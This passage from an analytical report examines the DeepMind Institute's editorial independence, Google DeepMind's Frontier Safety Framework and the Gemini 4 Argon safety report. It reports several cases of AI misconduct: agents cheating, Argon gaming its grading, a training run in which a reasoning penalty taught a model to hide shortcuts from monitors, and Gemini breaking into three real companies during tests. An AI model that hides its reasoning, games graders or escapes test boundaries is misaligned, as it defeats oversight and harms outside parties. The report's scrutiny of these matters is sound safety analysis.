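Among the known authors, only Cave is clearly an outsider. Bratton counts as one only if a visiting post doesn't make him an insider, and Imas only because of his second job. All three are academics. No artist or public body is among the confirmed authors, and the institute is not known to have named any as future contributors. Artists may have made the illustrations and animations.

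So the wider invitation is still mostly an intention. That is understandable after less than three months, because an outside academic may need longer to write a serious essay, and public bodies have their own approval procedures. The essays published in 2027 will be a fairer test, since the institute will by then have had time to commission people who first heard of it at the launch.

### The disclaimer

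According to the disclaimer at the foot of the home page, each essay is a conversation starter that presents its author's own thinking and research, and readers should not take it for Google's official position. The author is therefore responsible for the ideas in an essay.

The disclaimer matters more for Google's salaried researchers than for Cave, a Cambridge philosopher whom nobody would take for a Google spokesman. Shah and Dragan, for example, want regulators or developers to limit designs that hide a model's reasoning, but Google might one day want to use such a design. The disclaimer lets them make their case without committing Google to it, and lets Google publish it without first settling its own policy. Without the disclaimer, Google would probably have to approve every argument as its own or publish only bland ones.

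The separation is much harder to maintain when the author is an executive. Hassabis, for example, has proposed compulsory tests for frontier models in detail. An official in Washington who wants to know whether Google supports such tests could reasonably expect his opinion to shape the company's, given his seniority. But if Google's lobbyists later opposed a law along those lines, Google could say the essay gave only Hassabis's own view.

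This may be accurate. Executives disagree with one another, and Hassabis cannot settle Google's position on legislation by himself. But the arrangement is also convenient for Google, which benefits from the attention a Nobel laureate attracts and keeps its freedom to act differently. A director's essay is good evidence of what one influential person wants, but a reader who wants to know what Google will do should look for a commitment from the company.

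Taken literally, the disclaimer also covers the directors' introduction, which is the institute's only known statement of purpose and promises to publish people who disagree. If the introduction is also a conversation starter that reflects its authors' ideas, the promise comes from Legg, Manyika and Hassabis personally, and Google has made no commitment about how the institute will be run. The promise then depends on whether the three keep their word and on their positions in the company.

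The home page's slogan weakens the disclaimer in another way, by encouraging readers to trust the essays because of the laboratory behind them. Some Google DeepMind staff write personal newsletters on outside platforms, where readers can easily see that the writing is separate from their employer. An essay on a DeepMind web address, promoted at the top of Google DeepMind's home page, carries more of the laboratory's authority.

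Holding authors responsible requires accurate credits. Neely attributed *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* to Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, and added in brackets that the technology site The Decoder also credited Manyika. The institute's page names all three. It is unclear why Neely treated Manyika differently, and it may have been an oversight. But Manyika is the only one of the three who directs the institute, so a reader who relied on Neely's source line would not know that a director had helped write the essay.

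### Commissioning, payment and editing

The launch authors must have agreed to write before the public knew of the institute, so the directors or their staff presumably approached them privately. Hassabis's essay already existed, so nobody had to commission it. It is less clear how later authors came to write. Most of the known ones work at Google, so Legg could have asked them for essays, or they could have offered.

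There is no known procedure for submissions from strangers. A researcher with no contact at Google would not know what length or subject the editors want, or how long they take to reply. Many magazines also work mainly by invitation, and an open call on AGI would attract a huge number of manuscripts. But editors who rely on their acquaintances tend to hear from people who already share their interests, which matters more for a platform meant to publish wide disagreement than for an ordinary company blog.

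Google has not said whether it pays authors. Its own staff are salaried and may write their essays during working hours. Cave may or may not have received a fee. A fee would be ordinary, since magazines pay their writers, and would not show that Google had influenced his argument. Disclosing any fee would be easy for the institute and would spare outside authors some suspicion.

It is unclear how much of the editing Legg does himself. His own writing complicates any editing he does, because he co-wrote the introduction and the October essay on the economy, and is an author of the long paper that Genewein's essay is probably based on. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises editors to stay out of decisions about manuscripts in which they have an interest, and scientific journals usually hand an editor's paper to a colleague. Hassabis or Manyika could have edited the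 October essay, but the institute has not announced that either did.

### Peer review, legal review and corrections

In peer review, independent specialists read a manuscript before publication and advise the editor whether to accept it. The institute is not known to use it for essays. Colleagues may well have read the drafts, and an author would normally thank them in the acknowledgements, but such thanks are less informative than a formal review by someone the author did not choose.

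The lack of peer review matters more for an essay that reports an experiment than for one like Cave's, which describes hopes for society, because most readers cannot check an experiment themselves. Le Fil IA noted in mid-September that the study of cheating agents had not yet gone through peer review. About ten days later, the institute published its essay on the study. Readers who want to examine the evidence have to go to the paper, so the essay's reliability depends on the paper and on how carefully the authors shortened it.

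Google's lawyers may also read the essays before publication. It would be surprising if none did, because Alphabet is a listed company, and its chief scientist and a president of Google write about future products, rivals and regulation on one of its websites. There is some precedent in Google's research division. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had begun asking its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain sensitive topics, such as analysing faces and emotions. Reuters also reported that managers had asked for a positive tone in one paper. Those rules long predate the institute, and it is unknown whether anything like them applies to its essays.

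The institute has no public corrections policy either. According to the code behind the pages, the essay by Bratton and colleagues was last changed 13 minutes after it appeared, and the one by Imas and colleagues after 48 minutes. Changes made that soon are usually trivial, such as correcting a misspelt name or fixing a broken picture. But the code records only the time of the latest change, so readers cannot tell what was changed. Newspapers add a dated note when they make a substantive correction, and the institute could easily do the same.

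The handling of replies is the part of the publishing model that least fits its stated purpose. The disclaimer calls the essays conversation starters, but the site has no known section for letters, comments or responses, and none of the twelve pieces is known to reply to another. Neely's response is the sort of answer a conversation starter should produce, but he published it on LinkedIn and his own website, where readers of the original essay are unlikely to find it. The directors could publish an outside reply beside the essay it criticises, which would probably do more for debate than several new essays that never refer to one another.

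### How Google DeepMind clears research papers

Google DeepMind has a stricter and better documented process for research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing interviews with seven current and former research scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder to publish. Google DeepMind had reviewed papers before its merger with Google Brain, but the new process involved more vetting and bureaucracy.

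Researchers now had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Papers on generative AI that managers considered "strategic" had to wait six months. Former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to release discoveries that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer design today. Google researchers published it in 2017, and nearly all modern language models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, depend on it.

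The newspaper also reported that managers had stopped a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because they worried it would look hostile. A person close to the laboratory denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it regularly published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. Google said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The accounts came mostly from anonymous sources, some of whom had left the company, perhaps unhappily. Still, seven people described similar changes, which is fairly strong evidence that the process had become stricter, though weaker evidence of the motive in any single case.

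It is not known whether these rules apply to the institute's essays. A six-month delay would make little sense for a comment on current policy, and an essay without technical details gives competitors little to copy. But Google's authors know about unreleased models and could reveal a secret in an essay as easily as in a paper, so employees probably need some form of clearance, even if it is quicker than for papers. Cave, who has no such employer, needed only the institute's agreement to publish.

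The rules can affect the institute even if they do not cover essays. Legg wants the institute to explain DeepMind's technical research to a wider public, and authors can hardly explain research the company is holding back. Employees may also never propose essays about results they know are unwelcome, and outsiders would not know.

The agent swarm study is evidence that the filter lets some awkward results through. It showed Google's own model cheating, and both the paper and the essay came out. But the researchers tested only Gemini, so they did not show it losing to a competitor's model, the kind of result former staff said was hardest to publish.

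## How the institute differs from Google DeepMind's safety teams

The DeepMind Institute publishes arguments about AI, while Google DeepMind's safety teams study how to keep AI systems under control, test new versions of Gemini and supply the evidence Google uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Nothing Google has published gives the institute the right to order a test, see confidential results or delay a launch. Some of its authors can do some of these things, but only in their other jobs.

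### The research programme

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security* (Google DeepMind, April 2025) is a long paper that sets out the company's approach to safety research. Shah is the first of its thirty authors, and Legg and Dragan are among the others. The paper divides the dangers of AGI into four areas: misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm; misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions; mistakes, where a model does harm without knowing it; and structural risks, where harm comes from many people and systems interacting and no single one is at fault.

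Shah and his co-authors concentrate on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, they want to find dangerous abilities early, restrict who can use them and protect the model from theft. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment.

The first is to train a model that does what its developers want. This gets harder as models improve, because a person who cannot follow a proof or a large program cannot reliably reward good work. One remedy is "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge the work. For example, two copies of a model might argue about whether an answer is right, each pointing out the other's errors to a human judge.

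For the second line of defence, developers assume that the first has failed. They treat the model like an employee who may be untrustworthy, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help with both. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted over the previous year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on specific problems that stand in the way of AGI going well. Bilal Chughtai, whose resignation the press reported the day before the institute's launch, co-wrote the paper. The shift probably makes the team more useful to colleagues who have to assess a model before a launch date. It may also mean less work on the deeper understanding that would let people check a model without relying on its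 own written reasoning.

### The review councils

Two internal councils review the laboratory's work. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams responsible. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair it. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which works with the first council on extreme risks from powerful future systems.

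Both councils seem to have continued under the same people after the August reorganisation. The page still listed them on 4 September, a month after Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory, and there has been no known announcement of a change since. That is fairly weak evidence, because Google DeepMind is slow to update its website. On 24 November the site still listed Hassabis as chief executive, a post he had left in August.

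The councils' decision-making powers are less clear. Version 2.0 of the laboratory's safety rules, from February 2025, listed both councils among the bodies that might approve the response to a dangerous capability. The current version refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The councils may well still have this role, but outsiders can no longer confirm it from the rules.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

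Those rules are the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024. Google DeepMind lists four versions, and the newest known is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on capability thresholds. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower levels that cover significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the TCLs in an addition to a blog post from the previous September.

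| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, tracked level | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | No fixed level |
| Weapons, critical level | Give the same people enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks, critical level | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
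| Manipulation, critical level (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked level | Understand its situation and get around basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | No fixed level |
| AI research, acceleration, critical level | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
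| AI research, automation, critical level | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, for protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. A higher level means better protection. Google added Level 2+, which has extra precautions against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

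The threshold for accelerating AI research applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up progress, so Google can confirm that a model has reached it only after the acceleration has happened. Google DeepMind tries to compensate by setting an earlier alarm and using information about its own pace of research. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does, so its own experience should reveal what the models can do. That is sensible, but it means the most important evidence comes from inside the company.

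### What happens near a threshold

Before a new Gemini model is first released outside the company, the safety teams run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to the critical level for cyberattacks. They give it tools and extra computing time because an attacker would do the same. An alert threshold set below the critical level is meant to keep the model from passing that level unnoticed before the next assessment.

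If the model crosses the alert threshold, staff analyse the risk, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan. They might check users' identities, pay outsiders to report weaknesses or train the model to refuse certain requests. Then they attack these safeguards to see whether they work, and estimate the remaining risk.

A model that has reached the critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The release can go ahead only if the governance function agrees.

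Google DeepMind researchers built a safety case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and supported this with tests of its stealth and its awareness of its situation. Such an argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Once a model can scheme, its developer has to show that it is not inclined to or that people would notice. Under the Framework, monitoring the chain of thought is one of the safeguards Google may add when it considers the risk from using a model internally too high. The readable reasoning that Shah and Dragan defend in their institute essay is therefore also part of Google's safety plans.

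The process has some gaps. When staff judge the remaining risk of misuse, they may consider what other companies have already released. If a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but every company can apply it to the others, and the least careful one may then set the standard. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some precautions do little for society unless the whole industry takes them, which is a good argument for common rules like those Hassabis proposes.

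Another gap concerns the company's own use of its models. Safeguards against misuse have to be adequate only before external release. Those for misalignment and AI research must also be adequate before "high-risk" internal use, but not before further development. The company could therefore keep training a model that had crossed a critical level while staff worked on the safeguards, provided the weights were secure enough.

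The rules also give little detail about who makes decisions. The governance section is a single paragraph that names no person or council. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, considers the update an improvement overall but criticises the governance section as thin and the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities but does not promise to do so.

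### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September and said it was for coding, office work and cyber defence and would be available soon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the safety work on 13 October. Raluca Ada Popa is a computer security researcher and another author of the 2025 paper on AGI safety.

Google had probably begun testing the model well before 30 September, because tests on this scale take time, so the order of these two announcements does not mean that testing began only after the decision to release it. But once a company has publicly promised a model, a late warning from its safety teams becomes harder to act on.

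The full account, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), runs to more than ninety pages and follows the Framework's thresholds. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the teams worked out how someone might use the model to do harm and compared its abilities with the critical levels. Independent testers also examined the model in all three areas. Such testing has some precedent at Google DeepMind, which lists joint safety evaluations with national AI security institutes among its work with governments.

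In the weapons tests, the teams also looked for signs that Argon recognised a test and deliberately did badly. The Framework's rules are based on ability, so a model that deliberately gave wrong answers about pathogens would seem to be below the threshold, and Google would have no reason under the Framework to add safeguards for it.

The teams also tested whether the safeguards caught the dangerous requests they were meant to catch, and how well they withstood "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Google has a trusted access scheme, the Fairwind Program, presumably so that vetted users such as security professionals can get help that the public cannot.

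The longest of the main risk assessments, on loss of control, takes up at least thirty pages, compared with about twelve for weapons and seven for cyberattacks. Less than a year earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) called the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. Page counts are a crude measure, but the change suggests that Google now treats misalignment as a standard part of assessing a model.

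The teams found that models were automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process. This implies that Argon is below the critical level for acceleration, though Google was assessing its own research. Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

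The sabotage result is reassuring only if Argon did not identify the temptations as possible tests. The attempts to game the grading are in one way better evidence, because they arose during training and not in a test designed to provoke them. They show that a model can pass tests for a serious kind of misbehaviour and still cheat in smaller ways. Google's report gives readers far more to examine than a press release would, but an outsider would still struggle to estimate risk from these results. Cotra wrote in September that AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

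### The penalty that reached the written reasoning

The report also describes a training accident that bears directly on Shah and Dragan's essay. Developers often penalise a model for taking shortcuts, the kind of cheating seen in the agent swarm. In one run, such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. According to the passage, which Cheng (2026) quoted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and "not part of any production model", so the figures are not about Argon.

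During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages can be combined in a rough calculation if the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, which the report measured only indirectly.

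| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Taken without mention | about 11 | about 46 |
| Openly discussed | about 89 | about 80 |

On this assumption, silent shortcuts quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% figure is based on a word count, so it probably exaggerates the fall in open cheating. The model may have discussed its shortcuts more briefly, or in vaguer words that a search for particular terms would miss.

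The likely explanation is that a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by no longer writing about shortcuts, which is often easier than giving them up. Google compared the run with a similar one in which it had hidden the model's thoughts. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Both runs were small, though, and the effect in a large model could be stronger or weaker. Dragan and Popa cited the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

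Google has a particular reason to be careful here because, as Cheng also pointed out, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than any current model at controlling what its chain of thought shows. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist. He wrote that Gemini models generally do better on it than OpenAI's. A high score means a model could probably hide something if it had a reason to, but it does not prove that the model is doing so.

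### What an essay can do and what a report can do

Shah and Dragan's essay and the Argon report both discuss how AI reasoning can become harder to monitor. The essay proposes rules for everyone who builds advanced AI and is mainly concerned with new designs that do more of their reasoning out of sight. The report describes one Google training run in which the training made the model's reasoning less informative, though its design stayed the same.

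A policy limiting opaque serial depth would not have caught the accident, because a penalty doesn't change the number of hidden steps a model can take. The essay's alternative is to make developers show that people can still monitor a model. That might have caught the accident if the tests compared the model's reasoning with its actual behaviour. Korbak and colleagues had already asked developers in 2025 to consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor the chain of thought. The accident shows that developers need to consider the details of how they grade their models as well as the big design choices.

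The essay could hardly have established that point by argument alone, because someone with access to the training run had to notice the mistake and measure its effects. The report is a poor place to argue for a law. It covers Google's models, so an official would still have to work out what to require of every company.

They also reach different readers. A legislator could read the essay in one sitting, while the figures on silent shortcuts appear more than ninety pages into a technical document. The institute could explain such a result to a wider public, but none of its known essays is about it.

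Google's responsibility for the two texts also differs. The institute's disclaimer covers the essay, but the safety report is Google's own account of its product, so customers and regulators can hold the company to it. If a later Gemini model turned out to have learned from penalised reasoning, Google would have to explain why it departed from its stated practice.

### When Gemini entered three companies' systems

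The difference in responsibilities was tested in practice in September 2026, the month the institute launched. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during tests, and Google confirmed this.

An essay platform cannot do the work that an incident like this requires. Someone has to stop the test, find out how the model reached a real network and help the affected companies secure their systems. Investigators also need to know whether the model mistook the companies for part of an exercise, which would point mainly to a badly built test, or carried on despite evidence that they were real, which would point mainly to a problem with the model itself. To find out, they need the model, the logs and the instructions it received, all of which Google holds.

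The Framework gives the safety teams a role after an incident. Google DeepMind uses lessons from incidents in its risk areas to improve its tools, training and procedures. It may also revise its risk assessments and safety cases, and any material change to a safety case goes back to the governance function. The company reviews the whole Framework at least once a year, and more often if it has reasonable grounds to think the rules or its compliance with them are no longer adequate. A model breaking into three companies during testing seems to be a good reason for an early review.

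The incident also shows a limit of rules that focus on release. Tests happen before the release decision, and the Framework does not require safeguards against misuse for internal deployment or further development. The harm to these companies, which were outside Google, did not depend on whether customers could use the model. Better isolation of the tests would have protected them more than any decision about the launch.

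Google may also have legal duties. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defines these mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that hurt nobody may not count. Other laws on computer intrusion and data protection could apply, depending on what the model did and where the companies were.

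The institute had no known role in the response and did not need one. It could later explain to the public how a test can reach the real world, which would suit its purpose well, but none of its twelve known titles is about the incident.

### A comparison

The institute takes on broad questions about AGI, while the safety teams deal with narrower ones that have deadlines.

| | DeepMind Institute | Safety teams and review councils |
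|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Public discussion of AGI and its consequences | Making Google's models safe enough to use and release |
| Staff | Three directors with other senior posts; authors mostly from Google; no known full-time staff | Google DeepMind researchers, engineers and managers |
| Access to unreleased models | None known through the institute, though some authors have it through their other jobs | Yes, for research and testing |
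| Output | Essays | Research papers, tests, safeguards, risk assessments and safety reports |
| Power over a release | None known | The teams supply evidence; an unnamed governance function must accept the remaining risk |
| Answers to | Its three directors, who are Google and Alphabet executives | Google DeepMind's management and Google's internal governance bodies |

The safety teams have indirect power over releases. A researcher who finds a dangerous ability doesn't make the final decision, but can make it very awkward for managers to go ahead, because the Framework then requires further steps and a formal acceptance of the risk. Google has not published an example of the governance function refusing a release. It may have refused some, or the teams may have solved every problem before a refusal became necessary.

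Since August the safety teams have also worked under Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for delivering the models they assess. This arrangement is common in industry and can help safety staff get their work into a product early, but it makes the independence of the governance function more important. The public does not know whether that function reports to Kavukcuoglu or to someone above him.

The institute avoids this tension because it has nothing to hold back or approve. A government that wants to know whether Argon is dangerous should ask the safety teams, but the institute is a better source on what some members of those teams think the law should require.

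### The people who work on both sides

Legg, Shah and Dragan connect the institute and the safety teams, and Dragan's work shows the overlap most clearly. In September 2025, a year before her institute essay, she introduced an earlier version of the Framework with Helen King and the security executive Four Flynn (SiliconANGLE, 2025). She has helped present the company's safety rules, reported on a model tested under them and argued publicly for what regulators should demand.

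The main argument for this overlap is that these people have first-hand knowledge of their subject. Outside scholars can study a finished model, but they rarely see a training run go wrong or learn what a proposed rule would cost a developer. Shah and Dragan's proposal about hidden computation is based on research by Shah and his colleagues into how to calculate it. Writers who had never tested a frontier model might have asked for "transparency" without specifying anything a regulator could measure.

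The essays may also influence the laboratory's work. The Framework has no threshold for opaque serial depth, so Shah and Dragan have proposed something stricter than their employer's published rules. If Google later wanted to adopt a design that hid much more of its reasoning, colleagues and journalists could cite the essay against the decision. Ignoring a public position would embarrass the company, which gives safety staff a little more influence in internal arguments.

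There is also a good case against the overlap, because readers may find it hard to tell which role someone is writing in. Some may mistake Dragan's essay for a commitment by Google, despite the disclaimer. Others, who know the institute as a place for open debate, might treat an essay on AI safety by Google's staff as an outside assessment of Google's practice.

The overlap can also affect what people choose to write. Dragan would find it difficult to publish a harsh essay about Argon's testing, since she helped present that testing to the public. Shah would have a similar problem with his own group's research. This could happen without any dishonesty, because people tend to see the strengths of their own work, and it is much easier to write an essay about a general rule than about a colleague's mistake.

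Legg's position is the most delicate because he is both head of the AGI Safety Council and managing editor of the institute. After the Gemini incident, he might reasonably have wanted to see the investigation for the council and to get an essay for the institute about what had gone wrong. He could not have freely used any confidential information from the council in his work as editor. If he had turned down a critical essay, its author could not have known whether the reason was its quality, the need to protect Google's secrets or the council's own part in the events.

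For technical proposals such as Shah and Dragan's, the advantages probably outweigh the risks, because readers can judge the argument on its merits and the writers are asking for more than Google has promised. The balance is different for essays about Google's own conduct. The institute could at least state beside each of these essays what part the author played in testing or approving the model, and Legg could leave the editing to someone who does not sit on a safety council.

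## Whether an institute run by an AI company can be independent

Legg's two jobs are part of the wider question of whether a publication that Google owns and edits can judge Google fairly. Few people outside the company have discussed this in public.

### The reception

Most of the press coverage appeared within a week of the launch and described the institute and its first essays. Curi interviewed Manyika and Legg for Axios but quoted nobody from outside Google. Constantin and others drew on the launch essay and Legg's interview with the Financial Times. In France, 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l'AGI* (2026) called the essays very concrete and welcomed them as a sign that the debate had moved beyond broad warnings. Another French report, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*, came closest to raising the question of ownership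 by describing the institute as part of the company.

Researchers and policy specialists said less. Neely's reply to the essay on symbiotic intelligence is the most detailed known response to any of the essays, and it is about who should be responsible for a network of agents. Cotra and Winter both wrote that autumn about problems the launch essays also address, but neither article assesses the institute. By early December, no academic centre, government body or prominent critic of Google seems to have published an assessment of it.

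This silence is not an endorsement. The institute has no power over products, and it opened four days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, when journalists had bigger stories to cover. Critics also had less to attack than they did with Google's 2019 advisory council, because the institute appointed no outsiders whose records they could dispute.

### The case against independence

The argument against the institute's independence is that Google pays its directors and most of its known authors, and Google executives decide what it publishes. Google presumably pays for the website too. Some essays are about rules that Google would have to follow, such as compulsory tests for frontier models. An employee who writes for the institute therefore has good reasons to avoid conclusions that would hurt the company, even if nobody asks them to.

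Being run by an AI company is more likely to affect which essays the institute publishes than to make those essays false. Suppose an economist at Google has two honest ideas, one for retraining workers and one for a special tax on AI companies' profits. The economist expects the first to please the editors and the second to cause trouble, so only the first gets written. A reader could check every claim in the retraining essay and find nothing wrong, but would never learn about the tax.

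### The reply

Defenders of an institute run by an AI company can point to what insiders know, as Shah and Dragan's proposal on hidden computation illustrates. Anthropic made the same case for its own institute. IT Brief UK reported that developers of leading systems have details from safety testing, experience of how people use the models, and knowledge of how the models behave under stress.

But this is an argument for letting insiders write, not for letting them edit. An outside editor could also have published Shah and Dragan's essay, and might have asked them harder questions about Gemini.

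The institute's writers also sign their essays as their own opinion. Shah likewise stressed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his opinions were "mine alone". A signature carries some weight, because a researcher who signs an advertisement for an employer loses the respect of colleagues elsewhere. Still, a company may see a personal opinion before it is published. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he published a long post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He wrote that he was speaking only for himself and that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff beforehand. Both statements can be true, and knowing both helps readers judge the post. The institute's essays include no known statement about whether company staff saw them before publication.

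The directors promise that contributors will disagree, but disagreement alone would not show that the institute is independent. Researchers could argue for years over whether AGI will be one mind or many without criticising Google. An essay that Google's management would have preferred not to see would be better evidence.

### What the essays have said about Google

No essay published so far seems to criticise a decision by Google. The only known criticism of a particular company's product is about a rival's model, GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网, Shah and Dragan objected to the speed of its release and saw a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning.

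The criticism suited Google, but Google did not invent it for commercial reasons. Two weeks earlier, Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, had reported experts' worries about Astra, along with an assurance from OpenAI's chief scientist that the company was committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable. Shah and Dragan had also held their view since well before Astra existed. In July 2025, both signed the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, as did researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, which do not sell AI models.

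Press summaries of the essay mention no criticism of Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a related weakness, because it was unusually good at controlling what its chain of thought shows. It is unclear whether Shah and Dragan knew this in September. The essay on the agent swarm was about cheating by Gemini, but it contained no criticism of how Google runs its business.

The institute does better on whether it publishes ideas that would cost Google money or time.

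| Proposal | Possible cost to Google | Whether rivals would also pay |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on opaque serial depth | Less freedom to use designs that hide more reasoning | Yes, if a regulator set the limit |
| Proof that a less readable model is equally easy to monitor | More testing before release | Yes, under a common rule |
| Review of a model up to 30 days before release | As much as a month's delay | Only volunteers at first, later everyone on the American market |
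| A standards body with industry funding | Fees | Yes |
| A coordinated slowdown | Later products and lost revenue | Yes, by design |

An institute that existed only to advertise Google would have little reason to publish these proposals, which could set Google back substantially. If a flagship model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that time, although Google could shorten the delay by running its own final tests during the review. A limit on hidden computation might also restrict DiffusionGemma, one of Google's own models, depending on whether the regulator counted its intermediate steps as readable.

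However, all five proposals would eventually apply to Google's competitors too. A month's delay for every company would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, and a large company can pay for tests and fees more easily than a small one. No known essay includes a proposal for Google to act alone, such as by publishing the opaque serial depth of its main Gemini models.

Common rules may well be more practical than acting alone, but sacrifices a company makes on its own are better evidence of its sincerity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, gave Anthropic credit for bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifices, but still judged its safety culture inadequate.

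The record is also too short to prove much. Suppose an editor with complete freedom would publish criticism of Google in one essay out of ten. The chance of finding none in twelve essays would be 0.9¹², or about 28%, so the absence of criticism so far could easily be luck. After 50 essays, the chance would fall to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and luck would be a poor explanation. At the recent pace of one essay every two weeks, the institute will reach 50 in about a year and a half.

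### Gebru's departure from Google

Google's best-known dispute over research on its own technology ended with the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which were becoming important to Google's business. They argued that training the models used a lot of energy, that the models absorbed prejudices from huge, poorly documented collections of text, and that people could mistake fluent writing for understanding.

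Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says the company fired her.

Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, ignored relevant work and that its authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before it was due. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper came out in March.

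The most important detail for the institute is that the managers were apparently willing to see the paper published as long as Google's name was not on it. The institute's disclaimer deals with that problem, but it does not protect an employee from an angry manager. The case shows that an internal review can turn into a dispute about someone's job when the research concerns a technology the company depends on. It cannot show how Google would react today, because it is six years old and the company has since changed many of its leaders.

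### The departures from OpenAI's economic research team

A more recent case is closer to the institute's work on economics. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, citing four people familiar with the matter. At least two members of its economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and serving as an advocacy arm for the company.

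OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was itself putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and since widened its economic research.

Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, and it explains Cunningham's difficulty. A company that sees itself as responsible for solving a problem will want its economists to work on the solution, and a study that only makes the problem look worse may seem unhelpful. No similar complaint is known about Google DeepMind's economists, but Imas and his colleagues study the same subject inside a company that sells AI, so the same pressure could arise there. A sign of it would be a series of essays with long discussions of policies for governments and little about job losses that Google's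 own products cause.

### Studies of industry funding

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In computer science departments at four leading North American universities, they found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The comparison with tobacco is deliberately provocative, since tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on a known danger, whereas many grants from technology companies pay for ordinary computer science.

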